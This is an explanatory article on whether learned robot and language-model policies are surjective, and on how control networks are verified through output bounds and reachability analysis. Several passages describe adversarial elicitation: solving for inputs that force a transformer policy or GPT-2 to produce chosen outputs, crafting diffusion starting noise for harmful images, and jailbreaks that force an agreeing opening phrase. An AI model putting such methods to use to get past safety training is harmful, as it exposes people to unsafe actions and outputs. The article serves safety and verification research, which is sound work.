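# Can a learned robot policy produce any action? Surjectivity, reachability and the verification of control networks

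## What it means for a robot controller to be able to produce an action

A robot controller repeatedly computes what the motors should do next. It takes in an observation (the current sensor data, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles) and outputs an action (a command to the motors, such as a steering angle). The action space is the set of all commands that the robot's interface accepts. For a front wheel that turns up to 30 degrees either way, this is every angle from −30 to 30 degrees. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and a policy network is a neural network that serves as this rule. Engineers train the network from recorded demonstrations or by trial and error instead of writing the rule by hand, and the learned rule is stored in the network's numerical weights.

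For example, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its right wing. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a short formula turns those two estimates into a steering angle.

Learned policies of this kind now drive vehicles and are starting to run household and medical assistants, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). The survey also reports that these policies are hard to interpret and can fail on inputs crafted to mislead them. These weaknesses make it natural to ask which commands a policy network could ever send. That question can be understood in at least three ways, and the answers can differ even for the same robot.

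### A cart, a wall and a very small policy

A toy example is enough to pull the questions apart. A cart is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Its action a is an acceleration towards the wall, between −3 and 3 m/s², so negative values brake. Its policy is

a = 3 tanh(d − 2v).

Here tanh is the S-shaped function that maps any real number to a number between −1 and 1 with the same sign. The cart therefore speeds up when its distance in metres is more than twice its speed, and brakes when it is less. This controller is a neural network with a single neuron, whose weights are 1 and −2. The cart is also simpler than the aircraft because its observation is its physical state, the pair (d, v), whereas the aircraft's network has to work from a picture.

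The image of a function over a set of inputs is the set of outputs that those inputs produce. The image of the cart's policy over the single state d = 2, v = 1 is the action 0. The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that produce it. For the cart's policy, the preimage of 0 is every pair with d = 2v, which is a straight line. A function is surjective if its image is the whole target set. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) uses the equivalent standard definition, that every output in the target set has at least one preimage point. Doubling is surjective onto the real numbers, but squaring is not, because no real number has −1 as its square.

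What is the cart's image over all inputs? As d and v range over the real numbers, d − 2v takes every real value (set v = 0 and let d be anything). The function tanh is continuous and increasing, and it approaches −1 and 1 without reaching either. So the image is every value strictly between −3 and 3. For any target a in that range there is even a recipe for an input that yields it:

d − 2v = ½ ln((3 + a)/(3 − a)).

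For a = 2 the right-hand side is about 0.80, so a cart standing 0.80 metres from the wall gets the command 2, and so does one 2.80 metres away moving at 1 m/s. The recipe doesn't need unrealistic inputs such as negative distances. Each positive command goes to a cart at rest at some distance from the wall, and each negative command goes to a cart at the wall moving at some speed.

This policy is surjective onto the open interval (−3, 3) but not onto the whole action space, because no input yields exactly 3 or −3. The weaker notion of surjectivity that Jiang and Haghtalab use for trained networks ignores gaps of zero length, such as these two points.

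Surjectivity is easy to confuse with full support, which is a property of random policies. A random policy draws its action from a probability distribution that may depend on the observation, and it has full support if every action has positive probability (or positive density, for continuous actions). For example, a cart that can accelerate at any rate from −3 to 3 has full support if it draws its acceleration from a bell curve centred on 0 and cut off at those limits, whatever its state. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that full support does not carry over once the randomness is removed. If the cart always sends the likeliest action instead, its command is always 0. Conversely, the tanh policy covers nearly the whole action space but sends exactly one command in any given state. The difference matters a lot near a wall, where a policy with full support always has some chance of accelerating.

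### Three questions about one action

Take any action a. One can ask:

- Does any input at all produce a?
- Does an input from the operating domain produce a? (The operating domain is the set of states and observations for which the robot's makers intend it.)
- Does the running robot reach a state in which it takes a?

Some input produces the acceleration 2.95, namely any pair with d − 2v ≈ 2.39. Whether an operating input produces it depends on where the cart works. In a hall 10 metres long, the controller produces it when the cart is standing still about 2.39 metres from the wall. In a bay 2 metres deep, where the cart only moves towards the wall or stands still, d − 2v never exceeds 2, so no command exceeds 3 tanh 2, about 2.89.

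If the cart is back in the long hall and starts at rest, 2 metres from the wall, it never reaches the states in the operating domain that produce 2.95. It never backs away from the wall, because at zero speed the command is positive whenever any distance is left. So d stays at or below 2 throughout, and the command again stays at or below 2.89.

Both questions about inputs concern output reachability, which is whether a network can produce a given output from a stated set of inputs. They differ only in the set. The 2018 survey *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines the output reachable set of a network f over an input region as all the values f(x) for x in that region, which is the image of the region under f. The question about the running robot concerns state reachability. Answering it requires both the network and a model of the physics that gives the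 next state from the current state and action. The controller and robot form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation.

Researchers treat proving facts about a network's inputs and outputs as a separate problem from proving closed-loop safety. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for the input-output problem and expressly leaves out closed-loop safety. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call the input-output problem "open-loop" and describe the closed-loop problem as often even harder.

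When a robot uses cameras, its operating inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Earlier work on the taxiing aircraft shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels to make proofs manageable. Even then, most combinations of the 128 pixel values look like static rather than a runway, and the network still computes a steering angle for them. "Looks like a runway" is not a mathematical condition, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a system might meet in the real world. The operating domain of a camera-driven robot is therefore hard to define mathematically.

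### Danger lies in the pair of state and action

A safety requirement for a robot usually concerns an action in a particular state, since full acceleration, for example, is harmless on an empty track but dangerous near a wall. If some motor torque would wreck the gearbox in any position, however, it matters a great deal whether any input produces that torque. The simplest remedy then is to remove it from the action space.

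For the cart, the dangerous pairs are easy to find. Under full braking, at 3 m/s², a cart moving at v needs v²/(2·3) = v²/6 metres to stop. If d ≤ v²/6, it has no room to spare, and any command to accelerate is a mistake. Consider all such states with speeds up to 4 m/s, so 0 < v ≤ 4. There

d − 2v ≤ v²/6 − 2v = v(v/6 − 2) ≤ −(4/3)v < 0,

where the second inequality uses v ≤ 4. Since tanh keeps the sign of its argument, the command is negative in every one of these states. The policy covers every acceleration strictly between −3 and 3, and it never accelerates where it must brake.

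A negative command does not guarantee that the cart will avoid a collision, though. If the cart is exactly its stopping distance from the wall, it will hit the wall unless it brakes at full force. At that distance, the policy brakes at 2.9999 m/s² when the cart is moving at 4 m/s, just short of full force, but at only 0.59 m/s² when it is moving at 0.1 m/s. Safety therefore depends on whether a running cart reaches such states, and from suitable starting points it does not. The proof accompanies the discussion of the view that only inputs met in operation matter.

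Reversing the signs of both weights gives the policy a = 3 tanh(2v − d). It has the same image over all inputs as the original policy, so the images alone can't distinguish the two, even though the cart now accelerates in every state where the original brakes.

A policy with a small image can still be unsafe. The constant policy a = 1 can produce only one action, a fairly gentle one, but it drives the cart into the wall every time. Jiang and Haghtalab do not claim that a non-surjective network is safe, because the outputs it cannot produce may all be harmless.

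### The two claims in logical form

The cart can satisfy both claims because they have different logical shapes. Surjectivity is the statement

for every output y there is an input x with f(x) = y,

and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes it in just this way in a formal language for specifying networks. A safety property of the input-output kind is the statement

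for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.

Liu and colleagues define the verification problem in this form. The engineer chooses the sets X and Y. For a controller, *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo et al., 2019) suggests taking the valid states of the system as the input set and checking whether its image overlaps a set of control actions that engineers know in advance to be unsafe. Y is then everything outside that unsafe set. For the cart, X is the set of states with 0 < v ≤ 4 and d ≤ v²/6, and Y is the set of negative accelerations.

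A safety property fails exactly when some input in X has an output outside Y, that is, when the preimage of the forbidden actions overlaps X. Surjectivity guarantees that this preimage is not empty but does not determine where it lies. For the cart, the inputs that produce positive accelerations all have d > 2v, and none is in X.

Surjectivity does decide the matter in one case, when X contains every input the network accepts. If Y then leaves out even one action, a surjective network violates the property. Conversely, a network is not surjective exactly when the property "no input produces y" holds for some action y. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, can therefore treat deciding surjectivity, for a simple class of networks, as the complement of a verification task.

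*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines verifying output reachability as checking both that every input in a region has its output in a set Y and that every output in Y comes from some input in the region. The first condition is enough for most safety purposes, but the second matters to anyone who wants the robot to remain able to produce all its permitted actions.

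Neither formula includes time, which a claim about the running robot needs. Manganaris and colleagues give the general form of such a claim: for every initial state in a set I, the controller acting in its environment generates only trajectories that satisfy a specification. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through, and for the cart the specification could be "d stays above zero". Bollig adds that controller requirements often combine arithmetic with timing, such as requiring a quantity that crosses a critical threshold to fall back below it soon afterwards.

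One view of learned controllers is that some input can elicit almost any action. Jiang and Haghtalab support it with theorems showing that several common network designs, including one used on robots, are surjective for almost all settings of their weights, and they conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. A second view, common in the verification literature, is that only inputs met in operation matter, so proofs should cover the operating domain or, better, the closed loop. A third view, about design, is that a controller should be able to produce all the actions that are safe in its current state and no others. A cart in the middle of the hall would then keep its full range of accelerations, and a cart close to the wall could only brake.

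## The view that almost any action can be elicited

Developers usually try to make a network safe by training it further, rewarding harmless outputs and penalising harmful ones until the harmful ones stop appearing in tests. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that for several widely used designs, such training cannot guarantee that no input will produce a harmful output, because networks built to those designs are surjective almost regardless of how training changes their weights.

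### Why the claim covers almost all weights

A network's architecture specifies which operations it performs and in what order, and training sets the weights. Setting all the weights to zero turns many networks into constant functions, so it would often be false to claim that an architecture is surjective for every setting of its weights. Showing only that some setting makes it surjective would be of little use, since training may never find that setting. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore ask whether the architecture is surjective for all weights outside a set of zero volume.

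A single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix gives an example of such a set. Suppose the matrix has rows (p, q) and (r, s), so the layer turns two numbers into two numbers. Its outputs cover the whole plane unless ps = qr, in which case they all fall on one line or a single point. The four weights form a four-dimensional space, in which the equation ps = qr defines a three-dimensional surface. This surface has zero volume, just as a sheet of zero thickness has none in a room, so four weights drawn at random from a bell curve satisfy the equation with probability zero.

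An architecture is "almost always surjective" if, for all weights except a set of zero volume, the network can produce every output except perhaps a set of zero volume.

Applying this to a trained network requires assuming that training doesn't move the weights onto the thin exceptional set. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that the choice of data, optimiser and loss function adds enough randomness that the final weights are, in effect, drawn from a high-dimensional distribution. A natural objection is that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to favour matrices that nearly flatten some directions. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that a matrix that only nearly flattens a direction still reaches every output. If it shrinks one direction by a factor of a thousand, an output of 1 in that direction takes an input of 1,000.

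*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) treats the same step more fully for a related property, injectivity, which means that no two inputs give the same result. Its proof covers the trained network as well as the randomly initialised one. Jiang and Haghtalab have no such general proof for surjectivity, but their central theorem doesn't need one because it holds for all weights.

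### One residual block

The theorem concerns a component that modern networks repeat many times. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so a layer f becomes x + f(x). Layer normalisation, written LN, rescales a vector to a standard size: it subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. However large x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero. The arrangement known as Pre-LayerNorm puts the two together:

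g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

According to the theorem, g is surjective if f is continuous. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous function from a solid ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. In one dimension, the ball is an interval, and the function's graph is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, which must meet the diagonal.

The proof goes as follows.

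1. All the values LN(x) lie in a ball of limited size. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so there is a number M that the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds.
2. Choose any target output y. We want an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, which is the same as x = y − f(LN(x)).
3. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). An input that solves the equation is exactly a fixed point of F.
4. The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Set R = M + ‖y‖ + 1. Then F sends every point of the ball of radius R to a point inside that ball.
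5. By Brouwer's theorem F has a fixed point x* in the ball, and so g(x*) = y.

This holds regardless of what f computes. The layer can add only a limited amount to x, and x can be arbitrarily large, so the layer cannot cancel every input.

A one-dimensional example makes the proof concrete. Take the normalisation n(x) = x/√(x² + 1), which always lies between −1 and 1, and the layer f(u) = −4u. The block is

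g(x) = x − 4n(x).

The layer subtracts 4n(x) from its input x, and the size of this term is always less than 4, so M = 4. For the target 10, the radius is R = 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 and F(x) = 10 + 4n(x). The fixed point is x ≈ 13.99, where the layer subtracts about 3.99 and leaves 10. For the target 0, the equation is x = 4x/√(x² + 1), which holds at x = 0 and wherever √(x² + 1) = 4. Three inputs therefore give the output 0: x = 0 and x = ±√15, or about ±3.87. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one such input but does not determine how many there are.

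Training can ensure that only a distant input produces an unwanted output, but by the theorem no continuous layer can make that output impossible. Suppose the output 10 in the example is dangerous, and training replaces the layer with one that always subtracts 1,000, so that the block becomes x − 1,000. The only input that produces 10 then moves from 13.99 to 1,010.

Jiang and Haghtalab give a second proof that accounts for the number of solutions. It uses the Brouwer degree, which in one dimension counts the inputs that yield a given output, with +1 where the function is rising and −1 where it is falling. The proof starts from the function x, which reaches each output once while rising, and adds the layer gradually by increasing t from 0 to 1 in x + t·f(LN(x)). Because the added term is bounded, the solutions stay within a bounded range as t increases. They can appear or vanish only in pairs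 with opposite signs, so the total stays at 1, which means there is at least one solution. In the example, g is rising at −3.87 and 3.87 and falling at 0, so the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

The theorem also holds for any other normalisation that is continuous and bounded. Jiang and Haghtalab name several in common use, such as RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the average. Continuity depends on a small constant that implementations add inside the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. In n(x) this constant is the 1 under the root, though 0.00001 would be more typical. Jiang and Haghtalab leave it out of their formulas for simplicity, but the theorem would fail without it. With no constant, n(x) is the sign of x, and the block x + 4n(x) jumps from −4 to 4 as x passes zero, missing everything between. With the constant set to 0.00001, the block does reach those outputs, but a surjective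 network can produce many of its outputs from a very small part of its input space. Here, all the outputs from −3 to 3 come from inputs within 0.004 of zero.

### From one block to a policy

A composition of surjective functions is also surjective. To find an input that produces a given target, we can work backwards from the last block. We find an input that makes the last block output the target, then an input that makes the block before it output that value, and continue to the first block. With two copies of the example block in a row, the second outputs 10 when its input is 13.99, and the first outputs 13.99 when its input is about 17.98.

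The result extends to transformers, the architecture behind GPT and most other language models. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors. Each of its blocks contains an attention layer, in which every position takes in a weighted average of information from the sequence, and a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. In GPT-style transformers, both parts have the form x + f(LN(x)). The same proof applies if we treat the whole sequence as one long vector, so each block is surjective and so is any stack of blocks.

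In the older Post-LayerNorm arrangement, the normalisation comes after the addition, so the block can output only normalised vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for one simple kind of layer, such a block can almost always output every normalised vector. But the next block in a chain receives only normalised vectors, a case their result doesn't cover, and they leave chains of these blocks as an open question.

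Their robot example is a policy network for humanoid walking that Radosavovic and colleagues published in 2024. It is a transformer with a causal mask, which means that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. At each time step it receives the whole history of observations and of its own past actions, plus the newest observation. Writing a for observations and b for actions, the sequence that produces the third action is

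a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃.

Feeding past actions back in makes the robot's movements smoother, but it complicates the proof because an observation chosen to produce one action affects everything after it. We can solve this by choosing the observations in order. The first action depends only on the first observation, through a stack of surjective blocks, so some observation a₁ gives the desired action b₁. Once the observations up to some step have produced the desired actions, we keep them fixed, and the mask prevents later inputs from changing those actions. The next action then depends only on the next observation. Every layer at that position still has the form x + f(LN(x)), and the history affects only f, so some observation gives the desired action. By induction, the same holds for a sequence of any length.

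For a toy version, let the first action be b₁ = a₁ − 4n(a₁), and let the second also depend on the first:

b₂ = a₂ − 4n(a₂) + 2n(b₁).

Suppose an attacker wants the actions 10 and then −10. The observation a₁ ≈ 13.99 produces the first. That action adds 2n(10) ≈ 1.99 to the second, so the new observation has to contribute −11.99, which it does at a₂ ≈ −15.98. The memory of past actions changes which observation the attacker needs, but every action can still be produced.

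Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that some sequence of inputs, such as a video clip played to the robot, can induce almost any sequence of actions, however unsafe. The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose every observation freely, without requiring that the second observation be one the robot could receive after carrying out the first action. It also assumes that the network consists of these blocks all the way from observation to action, which has to be checked separately for actual robot networks.

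The theorem has a corollary for diffusion models, which generate images and, in some robots, movements. A diffusion model starts from random noise x and improves it over a number of small steps. In the deterministic versions, each step is

new x = x + (step size) · v(x),

where v is a trained network that gives the direction of change. If v normalises its input first, each step is again x plus a bounded term, so every step is surjective and so is the whole run. For any output there is a starting noise that produces it, and Jiang and Haghtalab point to an attack by Zeng and colleagues in 2024 that constructed starting noise for harmful images. The argument does need v to see x only through the normalisation. If some path in v could carry x around it, v might output −x, and one step of size 1 would send every starting noise to zero.

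The corollary's implications for safety depend on who picks the noise. An attacker who controls it can aim for any output, but a diffusion model normally draws its own noise from a bell curve. If the example block g were a one-step diffusion model, it would output 10 or more only when the noise was at least 13.99. The probability of that under a standard bell curve is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the dangerous output is possible but would almost never occur by chance.

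### Designs without the property

Strip away the residual connection and the result can fail. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that attention on its own is not almost always surjective. Attention weights each position by an exponential score. For a sizeable set of weights, the score that a vector gives itself falls so fast as the vector grows that a large vector receives almost no weight. Take the simplest case, with sequences of two numbers and scores of −1 times the product of the numbers. If the first number is 0, the first output is 0 and the second is

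b₂ = a₂ / (e^(a₂²) + 1).

This rises to about 0.28 when a₂ is near 0.86 and then sinks back towards zero. No second input gives an output of 1.

A two-layer network that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also fails the test if all the second-layer weights feeding one output are positive. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs, so that output can never fall below a fixed value. The same is true of GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that never drops below about −0.17. These results show that non-surjective networks occupy more than zero volume in parameter space, but not how common they are. The networks in the proof are rare among randomly initialised ones. With 64 hidden neurons and signs chosen at random, the chance that all the weights feeding a given output are positive is 2⁻⁶⁴. Other non-surjective networks may be much more common.

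The revised paper is inconsistent about LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The main text claims that two-layer LeakyReLU networks are almost always surjective if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, which is too strong. For example, let L(x) be x for positive x and 0.1x for negative x. Then L(x) + 0.9L(−x) equals 0.91x when x is positive and −0.8x when x is negative, so it never goes below zero, and slightly different weights give the same behaviour. An appendix gives a correct version, which guarantees surjectivity under an extra condition on the weights that this example violates. The mistake doesn't affect the results on transformers, which never use this claim. Linear attention, a variant that drops the exponential and takes less compute, fares better than standard attention, as Jiang and Haghtalab prove that its simplest form is almost always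 surjective.

The most telling negative result concerns autoregressive generation, in which a chatbot takes each output as its next input, with no new input from outside. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that no transformer of the kind described above is surjective over even two such steps. Each block changes the vector at a given position by at most a fixed amount, so the whole stack does too. Since the first output is the input to the second step, the second output must be within a fixed distance of the first. If the example block takes its own output of 10 as its next input, it produces 10 − 4n(10) ≈ 6.02. It can't follow 10 with −10, whereas the toy robot policy can.

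The robot receives a new observation at every step, so an attacker can freely choose a new input each time, whereas a chatbot's user chooses only once, at the start.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to prove a related limit. A computer works with finite precision, so it can distinguish only a limited number of inputs. A transformer that always chooses the most likely next word can therefore produce only finitely many different texts, even if the user can supply any number of arbitrary vectors in place of words, so it cannot produce most long texts.

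### A search on GPT-2

The theorems guarantee that inputs exist. To test whether they can be found, Jiang and Haghtalab searched for inputs that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce 45 target sequences of words. Twenty were sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. The search took one position at a time, as in the proof for the robot policy. It began with a vector of zeros, adjusted it over 200 steps of gradient descent until the output matched the target at that position, and moved on to the next.

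Gradient descent succeeded on all 45 targets, taking about 10 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a 50-token sequence takes a little over eight minutes. Success wasn't guaranteed, because gradient descent can get stuck. Its success on random strings suggests that the target doesn't have to make sense.

The experiment gave the search two advantages that a chatbot's user lacks. The search chose a new input at every position, so GPT-2 never had to continue from its own output. It could also choose any vector in the embedding space, the continuous space in which the model represents words, whereas a user can type only actual words. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, show how much typing only words limits a user. They study steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal state,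 and prove that almost surely no text prompt produces exactly the resulting state. Text prompts can produce only a countable set of states, which are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof leaves open whether some prompt could come close enough to produce the same words.

A robot policy resembles the experimental setup more closely than a chatbot does, because it receives a fresh observation at each step and many observations, such as joint angles, are already lists of continuously varying numbers. Jiang and Haghtalab did not run the search on a robot policy, however, so the evidence that such inputs are easy to find comes from a language model.

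### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who wants a surjective network to produce a certain output must first know that output. Jiang and Haghtalab consider this a real protection for chatbots. Getting a model to repeat a harmful text achieves little if the attacker has to supply the text, and surjectivity doesn't help them extract a stranger's personal details or a weapon design they don't already have. Robots lack this protection because the harm comes from carrying out the action, even if the attacker already knows what it is. For example, someone who wants a drone to hit an object at a destructive speed may well know the trajectory it has to fly.

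The protection is incomplete even for chatbots. Some attacks force a model to begin its answer with a stock phrase of agreement, after which it tends to supply the harmful details itself, so the attacker needs to know only the opening. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest studying how much of an output an attacker must know in advance to find an input that produces it.

The paper stresses that surjectivity guarantees only that some input produces a given output, and that finding that input may be intractable in the worst case. It doesn't treat this as reassuring, since an attacker needs to find inputs for only some harmful outputs, and the steady supply of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training) suggests that computation is seldom the obstacle. But those jailbreaks are text prompts to autoregressive models, which the paper's theorems don't directly cover. Their success shows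 that attacks on trained networks are often practical, but not that surjectivity is the reason.

Surjectivity also does not measure how capable a network is. The function that returns its input unchanged is surjective but does nothing useful. A robot policy can therefore have some input that produces each motor command without having learned to use any of those commands well.

The difference between full support and surjectivity, which the cart illustrated for random policies, also applies to language models. GPT's last step gives every possible next word some positive probability. Surjectivity adds control over those probabilities. GPT compares its final internal vector with a vector for each word, and a closer match makes a word more likely. An attacker can make a word nearly certain by choosing an input that makes the internal vector a large multiple of that word's vector, provided that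 no other word's vector matches it equally well or better. For example, if a word's vector scores 1 against itself and 0.5 against its only rival, the rival is 61% as likely as the word at a multiple of 1, but less than 0.005% as likely at a multiple of 20.

### Safety training and its limits

Jiang and Haghtalab distinguish two approaches to safety. One trains the restrictions into the network's weights, which keeps the system fast because nothing has to check its outputs afterwards. The other filters the network's outputs, as a robot's safety filter does when it replaces a dangerous command. Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that training is not a sufficient defence on its own. For networks made of Pre-LayerNorm blocks, the mathematics supports this if the aim is to ensure that no input can produce a given output, because no training method can do that while the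 architecture stays the same.

Training can still affect which actions occur in operation. In the example, only one input produces the dangerous output. If training moved that input from 13.99 to 1,010, and the sensor could never report a number above 100, the dangerous output could not occur in operation. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two blocks, because both are surjective.

The same point applies to tests that try to elicit bad behaviour. In discussing copyright, Jiang and Haghtalab note that GPT-2, given the right vectors, reproduced newspaper sentences written years after its training. A model's ability to reproduce a sentence therefore does not show that the sentence was in its training data, although people sometimes treat it as evidence of that. Jiang and Haghtalab urge similar caution about judging a model's safety from its outputs when the tester has manipulated the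 inputs beyond normal use. If every policy with a given architecture has some input that produces a dangerous command, finding one such input does not show that a particular policy is worse than the rest.

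## The view that only inputs met in operation matter

The surjectivity theorem allows an attacker to choose any list of numbers as an input, but a robot's sensors can supply far fewer of these lists. A joint sensor reports only angles the joint can take, and successive readings have to fit the laws of motion. Researchers who verify controllers therefore limit their proofs to a stated set of inputs or starting states.

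Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, give a practical reason to consider only the states a robot can reach. A fixed policy takes only one action in each state, so the states reachable from a small set of starting states are often a small fraction of all states. A proof has to cover only those reachable states, but it must also work out what the network does in each of them.

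### Bounding what a network outputs

Consider a very small network,

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x),

with inputs from −1 to 1. The simplest way to bound its output is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. Here x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) does too. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0, so the method gives the interval from −1 to 2.

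The true range is 0 to 1. For x below 0, the second term is zero and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. For x above 0, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The interval method gives a wider range because it treats the two terms as if they varied independently. Its upper limit of 2 requires ReLU(x + 1) = 2, which happens only at x = 1, and ReLU(x) = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0.

The error is always on the cautious side. The interval is enough to rule out a forbidden output of 3, but it can't rule out 1.5, even though no input produces 1.5.

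Linear relaxation does better by tracking how each quantity depends on the input. It bounds each nonlinear function with one straight line above and another below. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses an algorithm of this kind called CROWN. CROWN finds the range of each neuron's input, picks lines that are valid over that range, and combines them layer by layer to bound the network's output between two linear functions of the network's input.

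In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and above the line 0. Subtracting gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 1,

so the output is between 0 and 2. The lower limit is now exact. The upper limit depends on which lower line we picked: ReLU(x) also lies above the line x, and using that one gives f(x) ≤ 1, which is exact too. In larger networks some gap usually remains whichever lines one picks.

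Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the inputs, in this case at 0. On the left half, f(x) = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. On the right half, the two x terms cancel and leave 1, so the halves together give the true range of 0 to 1. Splitting is not enough without this cancellation, because plain intervals on the right half still give 0 to 2. A branch-and-bound program sets aside the pieces whose bounds exclude the forbidden outputs and splits the others again. Further splitting helps because, as Jafarpour and colleagues note, a smaller input interval allows tighter bounding lines.

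Another exact method hands the whole network to an optimisation solver. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, describe each neuron y = ReLU(z) with a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ),

where M is a number larger than z ever gets in size. If δ is 0, the constraints force y to equal z, and if δ is 1, they force y to be 0. The solver then looks for an input in the chosen set that leads to a forbidden output, and either finds one or proves that there is none.

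### Following the robot forward

Bounds on a single output don't show where the robot ends up after many outputs. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) define the reachable set at each time step as all the states the robot could be in at that step, given a set of starting states. The robot is safe as long as none of these sets overlaps the set of states to avoid. Computing the sets exactly is intractable, so they compute larger sets that are sure to contain them. If the larger sets don't overlap the states to avoid, the exact sets don't either.

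To carry out one step for the cart, suppose it updates its acceleration every tenth of a second and we know only that it is 2.0 to 2.2 metres from the wall and moving at 1.4 to 1.5 m/s.

1. Enclose the actions. The quantity d − 2v lies between −1 and −0.6, so the command 3 tanh(d − 2v) lies between about −2.28 and −1.61 m/s².
2. Push the states through the dynamics. The speed changes by a tenth of the command, so it is now between about 1.17 and 1.34 m/s. The distance is between about 1.86 and 2.07 metres.
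3. Check the result against the unsafe set. The cart hits the wall at d = 0, which is well outside the new range.
4. Repeat, with the new ranges as the starting set.

The computed range of speeds has grown from 0.10 m/s wide to about 0.17, but the true range after this step is 1.20 to 1.30 m/s, still 0.10 wide. The computed lower limit of 1.17 combines the slowest speed with the hardest braking, but the policy brakes hardest when the cart is moving fastest. The next step starts from the widened range and widens it again. After enough steps, the computed range of positions may include the wall, and then the analysis fails even if the cart is safe.

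Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming, in effect, that the controller could output its extreme values in every state. They avoid this by keeping the linear bounds on the action as functions of the state and substituting them into the dynamics before looking for the extremes. For the cart, the bounds then still reflect that it brakes harder at higher speed. They also split the starting set into smaller pieces. Compared with the best earlier method, theirs cut the over-approximation by a factor of five and took 150 times less computation.

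Jafarpour and colleagues treat time as continuous. They track the lower and upper corners of a box of states as a single system with twice as many variables, built so that every trajectory that starts in the box stays between the two corners. Simulating this system once bounds all those trajectories, so repeating the calculation on many smaller boxes takes little computation.

Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, use curved approximations for spacecraft. They write the spacecraft's state at an event, such as its closest approach to a target, as a polynomial in its deviation from a reference starting state. For a polynomial of degree n, the error bound is proportional to the size of the starting region raised to the power n + 1, so halving the region's size divides the bound by 2ⁿ⁺¹. Their program automatically splits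 regions where the error is too large.

All these methods can raise false alarms. Vinzent and Hoffmann, for example, group states by simple conditions, such as whether one variable exceeds another, and draw an arrow from group A to group B if the policy leads from some state in A to some state in B. If no chain of arrows connects the starting groups to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. If a chain exists, the policy may still never follow it, because the arrow into a group can end at one state while the arrow out of it begins at another.

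The same techniques can answer questions about actions. Akintunde and colleagues ask whether an agent "will ever perform a certain action" when it starts from a given set of states. For the cart that starts at rest 2 metres from the wall, the network never outputs an acceleration of 2.95 m/s². To find out whether an action is possible after n steps, they chain together n copies of the constraints for the network and the physics, add one more copy of the network, and require its output to be that action. The solver either returns a starting state and the sequence that leads from it to the action, or proves that no starting state leads to the action in exactly n steps. Covering all times requires increasing n until the set of reached states stops growing, which may never happen.

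In their experiments with a simulated pendulum, they asked about states. In one, they checked whether a pendulum that was leaning and falling to the left could be falling faster one step later. The solver found a case in which the network pushed slightly to the left when it should have pushed to the right. The starting angle they print for this case lies outside the range they say they searched, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. The mirror-image search on the right found no such case, so the network had learned to treat the two sides differently. In a second set of experiments, solving took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight.

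### Working backwards from a collision

Verification can also work backward from a collision to the states that lead to it. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, compute sets that contain every state from which the controller would enter a dangerous region within a given number of steps. A robot whose state is outside all these sets is safe for that many steps.

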